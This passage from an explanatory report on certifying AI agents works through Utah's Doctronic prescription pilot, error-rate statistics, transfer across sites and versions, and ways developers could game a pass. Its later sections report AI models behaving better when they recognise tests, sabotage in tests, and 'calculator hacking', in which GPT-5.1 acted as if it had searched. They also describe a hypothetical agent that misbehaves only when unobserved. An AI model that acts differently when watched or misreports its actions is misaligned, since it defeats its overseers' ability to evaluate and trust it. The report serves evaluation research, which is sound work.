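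The error rate may also change when Doctronic acts on the results. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. Suppose the AI currently approves 72 of 100 requests, two of them wrongly. After tuning, it approves ten more, including eight it had escalated unnecessarily and two it had been right to escalate. Its error rate among approvals would rise from 2.8 to 4.9 percent, even though most of the changes were improvements. According to the state's data sheet, the office welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

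### Outcomes that nobody observes

A physician's opinion is a substitute for the ideal outcome label, which is whether the patient did well on the drug. That label can never exist when the physician blocks a renewal, because nobody learns how the patient would have done on it. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes we can observe.

The same happens when a clerk rejects a refund that the agent proposed. The shop records an error by the agent, but the clerk might have wrongly refused an honest customer. The shop never sent the money, so it can't find out by waiting to see whether the customer's bank reports fraud. The agent's record therefore includes the clerk's mistakes, and an agent trained to avoid rejections could learn to repeat them.

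Blocking a renewal can also harm the patient. The office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment could have a stroke, and a count of disagreements between the AI and physicians wouldn't include the stroke.

When a renewal goes through, any harm may take months to appear. A 90-day supply that a patient received in mid-April would have lasted until mid-July, two months after the state published its five-month results. Gradual kidney damage could take longer to notice. The patient might then go to a hospital where no one knows about the pilot, and Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns of.

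Complaints and lawsuits are two ways the company could learn of an injury. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals. This would be fairer to patients and could also improve the safety data, since people have little reason to report an injury to a company that appears to owe them nothing.

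An absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. If 250 patients were all checked and none had serious harm, the rule of three would still put the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of harm at about 1.2 percent. Those patients also had a physician who could stop a bad renewal. To estimate the risk without physician review, we would need to know how many dangerous renewals the physicians stopped.

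In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said the state would track safety outcomes and whether patients took their medicine. After about three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was clearer. Looking at safety first is sensible, but some of the best evidence about whether review can safely end may then arrive only after it has ended.

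### When physicians review only some cases

In phase three, physicians will review a sample of renewals and, separately, the escalated cases. Mixing the two would give a misleading error rate. Suppose the system flags 100 of 1,000 decisions as difficult, and ten of these are wrong. Of the other 900, 18 are wrong, so the true error rate is 2.8 percent.

If physicians review only the flagged cases, they find ten mistakes. Dividing by the 100 cases they reviewed gives 10 percent, which is much too high, and dividing by all 1,000 gives 1 percent, which is much too low. If they also review a random sample of 100 unflagged cases, they can expect to find two more mistakes. That makes 12 in 200 reviews, or 6 percent, which is still more than twice the true rate.

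The correct calculation counts each case in the random sample nine times, because it represents nine unflagged cases. The two mistakes in that sample become 18, and the total is 28 in 1,000. This works only if the sample is random and the records show how each case was selected for review. If the company chooses the cases, or a physician skips the long ones, weighting can't reliably correct the estimate.

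### Testing the agent and the reviewer separately

A scheme can make a supervised record more informative in several ways. None solves every problem above, but each has different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them.

In a **blind double review**, two physicians judge the same request without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's answer. They must also judge requests on which the AI and the original reviewer agreed. The home-care evaluation described earlier similarly gave a scheduler both agreed and disputed cases.

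The overlap between two reviewers also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes both missed. Suppose one physician finds 12 mistakes in 500 renewals, the other finds ten, and eight mistakes appear on both lists. The second physician caught eight of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If the second physician also caught two-thirds of all the mistakes, there were 10 ÷ (2/3) = 15 in total. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. If only four had overlapped, the estimate would be 30 mistakes, including 12 that both missed.

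This calculation assumes the physicians miss different things. If both read the same history from the AI, both will miss the kidney disease the patient never mentioned, and the estimate will be too low. One of them should therefore question the patient again or look at the full medical record. This is expensive, but it is only needed for a sample. The same physicians could also judge renewals from ordinary clinics, which would show whether the AI is worse than the queue-based system it might replace.

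Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. Doctronic could likewise give its reviewers invented requests containing a known mistake, such as a dangerous drug interaction that the AI supposedly overlooked. If the reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate would be 60 percent. If they also rejected 3 percent of the AI's real recommendations as mistakes, its true error rate would be about 5 percent (3 divided by 0.6). With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent, which puts the error rate between about 4.1 and 6.5 percent.

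Using an approval rate as evidence assumes that reviewers are paying attention. Planting mistakes for them to catch measures this directly. The agreement doesn't require this test, and it would cost little, but realistic mistakes are hard to create. If the mistakes are too obvious, the reviewers will look better than they are. Reviewers who know about the test may be more careful than usual. The system must also prevent any invented prescription from reaching a pharmacy.

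**Random audits** can continue after full review ends, as Utah plans in phase three. They are good at finding common mistakes but poor at finding rare ones. If the AI handled 2,000 renewals a month and made a dangerous mistake in one of every 500, it would make four a month. Physicians who audited 5 percent of renewals would see one only about every five months, after about 20 had occurred. Doubling the sample would only halve the wait. Audits also happen after the renewal, too late to protect that patient.

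Doctronic could contact every patient a few months after a renewal, and the state could compare hospital records. This would catch mistakes that both the AI and the physician missed. But people with chronic conditions often go to hospital anyway, so the follow-up would need a comparison group. If 2 percent of similar patients would normally be hospitalised within three months, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent would require about 3,800 patients in each group. The first two phases together include only 1,250 patients.

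Patients who choose an AI service may also be healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who don't, and the office acknowledges that it doesn't know how they select themselves. Randomly assigning willing patients to the AI or to a physician would solve this. Randomisation could also reduce the selective labels problem where little is at stake. The shop could pay a random tenth of the refunds under $20 that a clerk would have refused, then see how many were fraudulent. It would be wrong to do the same with a blood thinner that a physician considers dangerous.

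Utah's agreement moves all the drugs on its list through the phases together, although a mistake with vitamin D is usually much less serious than one with apixaban, a blood thinner. The state could instead end advance review for vitamins and allergy tablets first, while physicians continue to approve the riskier drugs. The May memorandum takes a step in this direction by proposing extra precautions for three blood thinners, including apixaban: a first renewal of only 30 days, questions about bleeding before every refill, and a physician visit after about 90 days.

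Each risk group would then need its own record, since 500 good renewals of vitamin D are no evidence about apixaban. If each group needed 299 clean cases to show 99 percent reliability, six groups would need about 1,800. The approval rate for the drugs still under review would probably fall even if the AI had not become worse, because the easy cases would have left the sample.

Phase two could be a reasonable intermediate step for the low-risk drugs. The patient is usually already taking the medicine, so if a physician checks the renewal the next morning and calls the patient about any problem, one extra day on the drug will rarely do much harm. The record would then cover decisions that the AI had made alone. But the agreement doesn't set a deadline for this later review, and the state promises in its letter only that it will happen soon after the prescription. A physician may also be more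 reluctant to call a renewal wrong once the patient has the pills.

Some risks are easier to find by reviewing the drug list than by waiting for a mistake. After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns, the office consulted clinical experts and proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that the list no longer included a heart-rhythm drug and several others. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, phase one might have included only one or two people on flecainide, and their renewals could easily have gone well.

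## Does a pass hold for other users, other tasks and later versions?

Even if reviewers judge every case in a pilot correctly, the result applies only to cases like the ones they saw, but the approved scope is usually wider. It may cover customers who were not in the pilot, kinds of request that never came up, and later months when the agent runs on a different model.

### Why pilots contain too many easy cases

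Suppose the refund agent is right on 99 percent of routine requests and 80 percent of hard ones, such as disputes over worn shoes. If *r* is the share of requests that are routine, its overall accuracy is

0.99*r* + 0.80(1 − *r*).

In the pilot, 95 percent of requests are routine, so the agent scores 98 percent and passes the shop's 95 percent mark. After launch, only 70 percent are routine and it scores 93 percent, although it hasn't become worse at either kind of request. It meets the mark as long as at least 79 percent of requests are routine.

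Several ordinary decisions skew a pilot towards routine cases. If the shop asks for volunteers, it may get customers who write unusually clear messages (Utah's patients also selected themselves). A careful manager gives a new agent simple requests first. The agent may also pass difficult requests to a clerk, which protects customers but keeps those requests out of its record. If the shop later cuts escalations to save staff time, the agent will have to decide kinds of cases it has never decided before.

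Staff can change the mix of requests without meaning to. Suppose clerks choose which requests to give the agent. In the first week, 20 percent of those requests are hard, and the agent scores 95 percent. The clerks notice that it struggles with worn goods and keep more of those requests for themselves. By the fourth week, only 5 percent of the agent's requests are hard and it scores 98 percent, even though it has not improved.

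### Correcting for a different mix

The shop can correct for this if it records results by type of request. It multiplies the agent's accuracy on each type by that type's expected share of requests, which it can estimate from last year's records, and adds the results. With 70 percent routine requests, this gives 93.3 percent, so the shop would have known before launch that the agent was likely to fall below the required accuracy.

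The forecast is imprecise when the pilot includes few hard cases. In a pilot of 1,000 requests with 50 hard ones, the reweighted figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the raw score. The true figure could be between 90 and 97 percent, so the shop still couldn't tell whether the agent meets the mark. If the shop deliberately included 300 hard requests, the margin would fall to about 1.5 points, which is enough to show that the agent falls short.

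Reweighting also assumes that the hard requests in the pilot resemble later ones. If volunteers explain their disputes more clearly than other customers do, then after launch the agent might get only 70 percent of hard requests right, and the forecast would be three points too high.

Weighting can't correct for a type of request that is missing from the evaluation data. Suppose the shop starts selling furniture, and furniture makes up 5 percent of refund requests. If the agent keeps its 98 percent accuracy on everything else, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 93 to 98 percent, depending on how it handles furniture. The shop can leave furniture refunds to the clerks until it has evidence of how well the agent handles them, but it first has to recognise that they are a new type of request.

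A pilot's data can be used to estimate how often later requests will be of a type the pilot missed. I. J. Good developed a formula for this from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next case is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If 1,000 requests include 12 types that came up once, about 1.2 percent of further requests should be of new types. This applies only to requests from the same source, so a pilot with volunteers will probably give too low a figure for other users.

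An organisation can also change the task. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff then use the software to decide which employees to promote, and feed it attendance records and performance reviews. The assessment for hiring provides little evidence of how well the software works for promotion decisions, even if the ranking method is the same.

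### From one hospital to another

Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether results transfer between sites, because many hospitals use the same software. In 2018 the health-records company Epic released a model that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Starting in 2021, researchers outside the company published validations, and several found that the model performed poorly.

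A common measure of a sepsis model is its AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the model's first version found values from 0.47 to 0.83. One possible cause was that this version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

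The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four US health systems that had all made this adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| Health system | AUROC | Alert score that catches 60% of scored sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases too early for a usable score |
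|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but a hospital couldn't safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. The ranking of the sites also depends on the measure. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's, partly because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

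Much of the difference probably comes from case mix. At Emory, 72 percent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at Michigan. The model seems better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than ones that develop in hospital. Michigan's patients also tended to have more complicated cases.

The last column shows how excluding some cases can make a result look better. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alert that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases catches only about 42 percent of the total.

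There is less evidence of this kind for AI agents. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) comes closest. It has agents build medical prediction models, then tests them on patients from other places or later years. Scores barely changed in one test on a later period and one on new hospitals. In another test, on a different group of breast cancer patients, models built by two research agents kept only 85 to 86 percent of their original score, while those built by two coding agents kept 97 to 99 percent.

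An agent's main score therefore didn't reliably predict how well its work would transfer. The agents also rarely looked for weak spots, checking results by age or sex in only six of 168 valid experiments. However, the benchmark tests what the agents built, and a deployed agent that can ask questions and look things up might adapt better to a new site.

*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) goes further and doubts that any amount of general performance can validate an agent for a particular company, partly because a company's rules and systems are private, so the model never saw them in training. This seems right about final approval but too pessimistic about evidence from other companies. If the refund agent has worked well in ten similar shops, the eleventh has good reason to start a pilot, perhaps a shorter one, though it still has to check that the agent applies its returns policy correctly.

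### Which changes void the record?

The shop gave its pass to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions, any of which may change. CERRE groups the changes that could affect a system's risk into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the human oversight. For the refund agent, these changes might include the following.

| Change | Example | What the shop should test again |
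|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider releases a new version | Every type of decision |
| Instructions | New wording about worn goods | Every type of decision, at least on past requests |
| Tools | A different payment service | Payments, and what the agent does after an error |
| Permissions | The refund limit rises from $100 to $500 | Expensive orders, and the pass mark itself |
| Safeguards | The card check accepts replacement cards | Payments to the wrong person |
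| Oversight | Clerks stop reviewing small refunds | The agent's error rate without review |

Even a change of wording can justify retesting everything, because instructions and models can interact. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) tested instructions distilled from one agent's experience on agents with other models or other surrounding software. Of 135 such combinations on a customer-service benchmark, only one showed a clear gain after a strict statistical correction. A less strict correction added two clear losses, both when instructions moved between model families. Instructions that matched the agent had a modest advantage on average. The tests were too small to rule out effects in the other combinations, so the results are a reason to retest after a change but weak evidence about how often a change does harm.

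Some changes happen without the shop's knowledge. The provider may replace the model without changing the product's name, or a supplier may update software that the agent uses. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because its developers validated it on the old estimates.

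The shop can ask the provider for a fixed version of the model and for notice before any change to it. It can also run the same 200 past requests through the agent every night. If accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent, mistakes would rise from about 4 to about 14, and someone could investigate the next morning. The nightly test wouldn't detect a change in the customers, because its requests stay the same.

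### How much of the old record carries over

An agent that changes monthly would never build up much of a record if every change erased all of it. CERRE points out that under the Blue Guide, the official handbook to EU product rules, a company that makes a major modification needn't repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect. This works well for the separate components of a refund agent. If the payment service rejects unfamiliar cards and nobody has changed it, its test results still hold after a new model is installed. It works less well for the model, because nobody can be sure that an instruction to sound friendlier won't also make the agent more generous with refunds.

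The shop can compare the agent's decisions directly by running the same 1,000 past requests through both versions. Suppose the old version gets 20 wrong and the new one 22, including 15 that both get wrong. That leaves five that only the old version gets wrong and seven that only the new one does. The new version's error rate is 0.2 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the shop can rule out an increase of more than one point. If it had tested the versions on two separate sets of 1,000 requests, the margin would have been about 1.3 points, too wide to rule that out.

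This lets the shop apply much of the old version's record on common mistakes to the new one, but not its record on rare mistakes. If the old agent completed 28,000 actions without a critical incident, a replay of 1,000 requests can't show that the new one would have done the same. The shop could give the old record partial weight, as some researchers have proposed for vehicles that move to a new setting. At 10 percent weight, the 28,000 actions count as 2,800, and the upper bound on the incident rate rises from about 1 in 9,300 to about 1 in 930. The shop would have to choose that weight by judgment, since no replay can confirm it.

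### Recertify, plan ahead or monitor

The strictest policy is to repeat the full certification for every release. This is simple and doesn't require anyone to predict which changes matter, but it can be slow. The Agentic Trust Framework requires at least 14 weeks to reach its top level, so an agent that gets a new model every three months would never reach that level if each new model restarted its evaluation.

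Strict recertification can also keep worse versions in use. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of reassessment in Europe often leads manufacturers to sell medical AI that doesn't change after its release. Such a model can gradually become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

A second policy is to agree on some changes in advance. The FDA allows this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new application. Healthcare Dive notes that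 changes must stay within the device's intended use.

The second version of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans, was tested against the first. The first version used only the scan. The second adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if these are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Under their plan, the new version would pass if it was at most ten percentage points worse. It detected 44.6 percent of cases, compared with 41.0 percent for the old version. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the new version passed.

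The ten-point margin is generous, since a version that lost ten points would miss almost a quarter of the cases that the first version caught. The pat data date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison can't show how well either version works on current patients. But the plan also had a useful requirement that the new version meet the original fixed targets for both kinds of error.

A fixed target matters when there are many updates. If each release of the refund agent is allowed to be one point worse than the previous one, the agent could fall from 98 to 93 percent over five releases without failing any comparison. The shop can prevent this by comparing every release with the version that first passed.

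A plan for the refund agent might allow new models from the same provider and routine updates to the returns policy, as long as the agent passes a replay and causes no critical incident in a week of shadow mode. A higher refund limit or a new tool would need a new approval. Such plans only cover changes that someone has foreseen. Freyer and colleagues support a proposal to add them to EU medical device law, but argue that they don't suit systems that keep learning, or agents that consult databases whose contents change. They also report that in countries such as the United States, how much flexibility the plans allow in practice depends on what the regulator will accept.

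The third policy is to monitor the agent continuously and demote it if its results get worse. Only this policy can catch a change in the customers or an unannounced update. Suppose clerks grade a random 500 of the agent's 10,000 decisions each month, and its error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent. They would then expect to find 25 mistakes instead of 10. If the shop demotes the agent whenever they find 18 or more, it has about a 94 percent chance of catching the change in the first full month, with a false alarm only about once in six years. By the end of that month, however, the agent would have made about 300 extra mistakes.

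Monitoring, like the random audits in Utah's plan, is poor at finding rare mistakes. It can also mislead if the system influences the data. In the sepsis study, the definition of a case depended partly on doctors' orders for antibiotics and lab cultures. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which could make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new model was introduced, so the effect was probably small in this study.

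Demoting an agent also requires another way to do its work. If the shop has let most of its clerks go, it can't suddenly give the rest 10,000 requests a month, and the provider may have withdrawn the previous model. For most agents, it makes sense to combine a plan for routine updates, fresh approval for wider permissions or new tasks, and monitoring throughout. The shop would also need to keep enough trained clerks to take over.

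### What EU law requires after approval

The EU's AI Act combines all three policies for high-risk systems. A shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as one, but an agent that ranks job applicants would. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Providers can therefore avoid some reassessments by describing future changes broadly at the start.

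The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems, which could help in cases like the hospital with linked models. The article sets no minimum sample and no error rate at which a provider must withdraw a system.

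The duty has little practical force so far. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't postpone Article 72, which the tracker Digital Policy Alert lists as applicable to AI in regulated products since August 2, 2026. But the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor compliance with don't apply yet. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

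The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from redoing old approvals, but it gives them a reason to put off improvements. It also continues to apply if a system's users and cases change but its design does not. The refund agent's users and cases had changed in this way when its accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent.

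## Can a developer or an agent earn a pass it does not deserve?

A developer usually gains from a pass whether or not its agent is ready, and it often controls the records an assessor sees. The agent may also behave better during testing than in use, with or without the developer's knowledge. Even when everyone is honest, a pass can be wrong because samples are small and conditions change.

### A better record for the same agent

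Suppose a developer wants to sell the shop a refund agent that is right 93 percent of the time, but the shop requires more than 95 percent over a month. The developer can get a passing score in several ways without changing the agent.

The developer could choose which month's results to submit. With 100 graded cases a month, this agent has a 16 percent chance of scoring above 95 percent in any one month by luck. Over a year, the chance that it does so in at least one month is 88 percent. A month with few disputed returns would raise the odds further.

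A developer could raise its agent's score by excluding some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 70 mistakes in 1,000 requests, for an accuracy of 93 percent. If the developer removes 22 of those mistakes as "technical faults" or "outside the approved scope", 930 of the remaining 978 decisions are correct, or 95.1 percent. Some exclusions are fair, such as messages the developer's own staff sent to check the connection. But fair exclusions should remove correct decisions too, so an assessor who grades the excluded cases has a good chance of noticing that they are all mistakes.

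Relabelling mistakes works almost as well. To pass, the developer needs to persuade the graders that 21 of the 70 mistakes were defensible readings of the returns policy. If the rule allows no critical incidents, a single label can decide the result, for example when someone records a payment to a stranger as an error in the customer's data.

The developer could also tune the agent to whatever the shop measures. If the shop counts complaints, an agent that pays almost every refund will score very well. If it counts failed tool calls, the agent can avoid them by handing every complicated order to a clerk. These are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people aim at it.

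An agent can earn an undeserved pass without anyone planning to cheat. A developer who believes in the agent will probably look hard for an excuse when it fails but accept its successes without checking them.

### Submitting until one version passes

Now suppose the developer submits 20 versions, each truly right 93 percent of the time and each tested on 100 cases. Each has about an 84 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.84²⁰, or about 3 percent, and the chance that at least one passes is about 97 percent. On average, about three will pass. Each passing version's certificate will show a score of at least 96 percent, but in use the version will be right about 93 percent of the time.

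This calculation assumes that every version gets a fresh set of requests. If all 20 face the same 100 requests, similar versions will tend to fail the same ones, and the developer is less likely to get a pass by luck. But the developer can then learn which requests the versions fail and fix only those failures.

The shop could raise the pass mark to allow for 20 attempts, but to keep the overall chance of a lucky pass to 5 percent, it would have to require 100 correct decisions out of 100. An agent as good as the clerks, at 98 percent, would pass only 13 percent of the time.

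A larger sample gives much better protection. In the 311-case test described earlier, which allows nine mistakes, a 93 percent version passes about once in 770 attempts. The chance that at least one of twenty such versions passes is less than 3 percent, and a 98 percent agent still passes nine times out of ten. But this protects the shop only against agents that are clearly too weak. A version exactly at the 95 percent limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, and a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

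Banning resubmission would punish developers who find a fault and repair it. The shop could instead ask the developer to list every earlier attempt and what changed after each one. It could also let the developer pick its best version, which the shop would then test once on new cases.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is for the shop and the developer to write down the dates, the pass mark, the reasons for excluding a case and the definition of a critical incident before the first case arrives. They won't foresee everything. If the payment service fails for two days in the second week, they may reasonably disagree about whether to count those days, so they should report the result both ways.

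Complete logs let others check the exclusions, but they contain names, addresses and sometimes the medical reason for returning a product. Removing these details protects customers but can hide facts a reviewer needs, such as whether two requests came from the same household. If customers can opt out, the logs will also lack records from the people who care most about privacy.

An outside auditor can limit this risk by reading a random sample of cases. If the developer has relabelled 21 of 1,000 cases, a sample of 150 has about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them and will include about three on average. The auditor has to choose the cases and needs enough access to the returns policy, the payment records and the agent's instructions to judge them. A developer may regard some of that material as a trade secret.

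A tamper-evident record is a further defence because it makes later changes visible. Accenture describes a "chain of evidence" for each agent it certifies. The chain contains a fixed snapshot of the code, the test plans, the test and security reports, and a bundle with cryptographic verification.

Such records usually rely on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one character. In a log, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so altering case 400 changes every hash from there on. If the developer sends the latest hash to the shop every evening, the developer can't rewrite last week's cases without the shop being able to detect it.

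Matching hashes show that nobody altered the data after logging them, but not that the developer logged every case or that anyone judged the cases well. The hashes will still match if 22 failures never entered the log or if some of the logged labels are wrong.

The shop can check for missing cases by comparing the log with a record that the developer doesn't control. If the shop's mail system received 1,000 refund requests and the log contains 978, somebody has to explain why the other 22 are missing. The shop can check the labels only by having someone other than the developer read the cases.

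### When the agent recognises the test

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might do something similar even if nobody programmed it to, because it may have learned what tests look like and how people expect it to behave in them.

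Most tests are easy to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six groups of ordinary tests with the same model in production. A separate copy of the model read each record and judged whether it came from a test. Automated monitors also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or about how people oversee it.

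| Measure | Ordinary tests | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about the oversight process | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being tested (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.8% | 0.018% |

The copy often recognized tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the production conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

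The first row measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked to, but a model could have that ability and never use it. The other two rows are closer to the real concern, though they depend on the model saying what it is thinking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the language model Beam, points out that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use, but in tests where users try to talk it out of its rules, it sometimes remarked on the attempt.

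Published rates for other models have been much higher, though they come from different tests and aren't comparable with Beam's. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. The evaluator Apollo Research found that it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness of being tested was so strong. All three models are now several releases old.

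It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. OpenAI has written that such recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In an experiment summarised by Longterm Wiki, an intervention inside a model reduced how often it remarked on being tested, from about 80 percent of cases to between 0 and 40 percent. Its misaligned behaviour rose from zero to between 1 and 9 percent, which suggests the model had been behaving better because it recognised the test.

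Other results show the opposite. In the comparison by Hsu and Arnesen described earlier, models did worse in safety tests than in production. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes research on Google's Gemini agents in which sabotage fell almost to zero once the tests were more realistic and did less to push the agents towards misbehaving.

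To fix a test that models recognise as a test, its designers need to know which cues reveal it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute takes records of its own staff using a Claude coding agent, summarises the tasks, and reruns them in its test environment. If a model identifies the rerun as a test but not the original session, the cue must come from the environment, since the task is the same.

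### Tests built from production conversations

Real requests lack most of these cues, which is a strong reason for a gate to use such requests. In December 2025, OpenAI published what it called production evaluations, built from real conversations. According to Longterm Wiki, models showed far less awareness of being tested in these evaluations than in OpenAI's usual pre-release tests. The evaluations also revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

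Deployment simulation, the method in the paper by Williams and colleagues, turns this idea into a forecast. It takes a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and that rate is the prediction for the weeks after release. On all three measures in the table, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

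Williams and colleagues applied this simulation to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a type of disallowed content, such as sexual material, changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

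The team also stated in advance how it would measure success. On that measure, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than a naive guess that nothing would change, and the paper reports this. Without a measure chosen beforehand, the result could easily have passed for a success, because the forecasts were closer than the naive guess for 11 of the 20 kinds. The precaution wasn't perfect, because the forecasts used an improvement to the method that came after GPT-5.4's release, although the team froze the forecasts before looking at the production results.

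A gate couldn't yet rely on these forecasts alone. The largest error was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it occurred in 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its actions change its environment, and old records may not contain the response to a new action. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate plausible tool responses, and tested this simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, after the simulator got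 access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

Even a convincing simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million, as would any sample of that size. Old conversations also reveal little about what a model will do with a new tool, because users could not ask the model to use it.

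### What good conduct cannot rule out

A live pilot is more realistic than any simulation, but the agent may still be able to tell it apart from unsupervised deployment. During a supervised pilot, the agent's instructions might mention that a clerk approves each payment, and its payment requests might come back marked as approved. Those signs disappear after promotion, so the pilot record can't show how the agent behaves when it has reason to think that nobody is checking.

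More generally, *Where we are on evaluation awareness* observes that passing a test places a model in a group of possible policies that look the same under that test, some of which may differ elsewhere. Suppose agent A always follows the returns policy. Agent B does too, except when an order is above $500, and the pilot includes only orders under $100. Both would produce the same record in the pilot, so

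odds of A after the pilot = odds of A before the pilot × 1.

If the shop thought A was 99 times as likely as B beforehand, it should still think so after 28,000 clean refunds. The record is good evidence that the agent doesn't misbehave at random, but no evidence that it won't misbehave under conditions that haven't occurred.

The same is true of a new clerk, but most shops promote clerks anyway because they have some idea of how people usually behave. They know far less about how a new AI model will behave. The shop can test the agent with orders above $500, though the agent might recognise the test. It can also have the payment service refuse any refund above $100 unless a clerk approves it, which works whichever agent the shop has.

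### Attackers who arrive after the pilot

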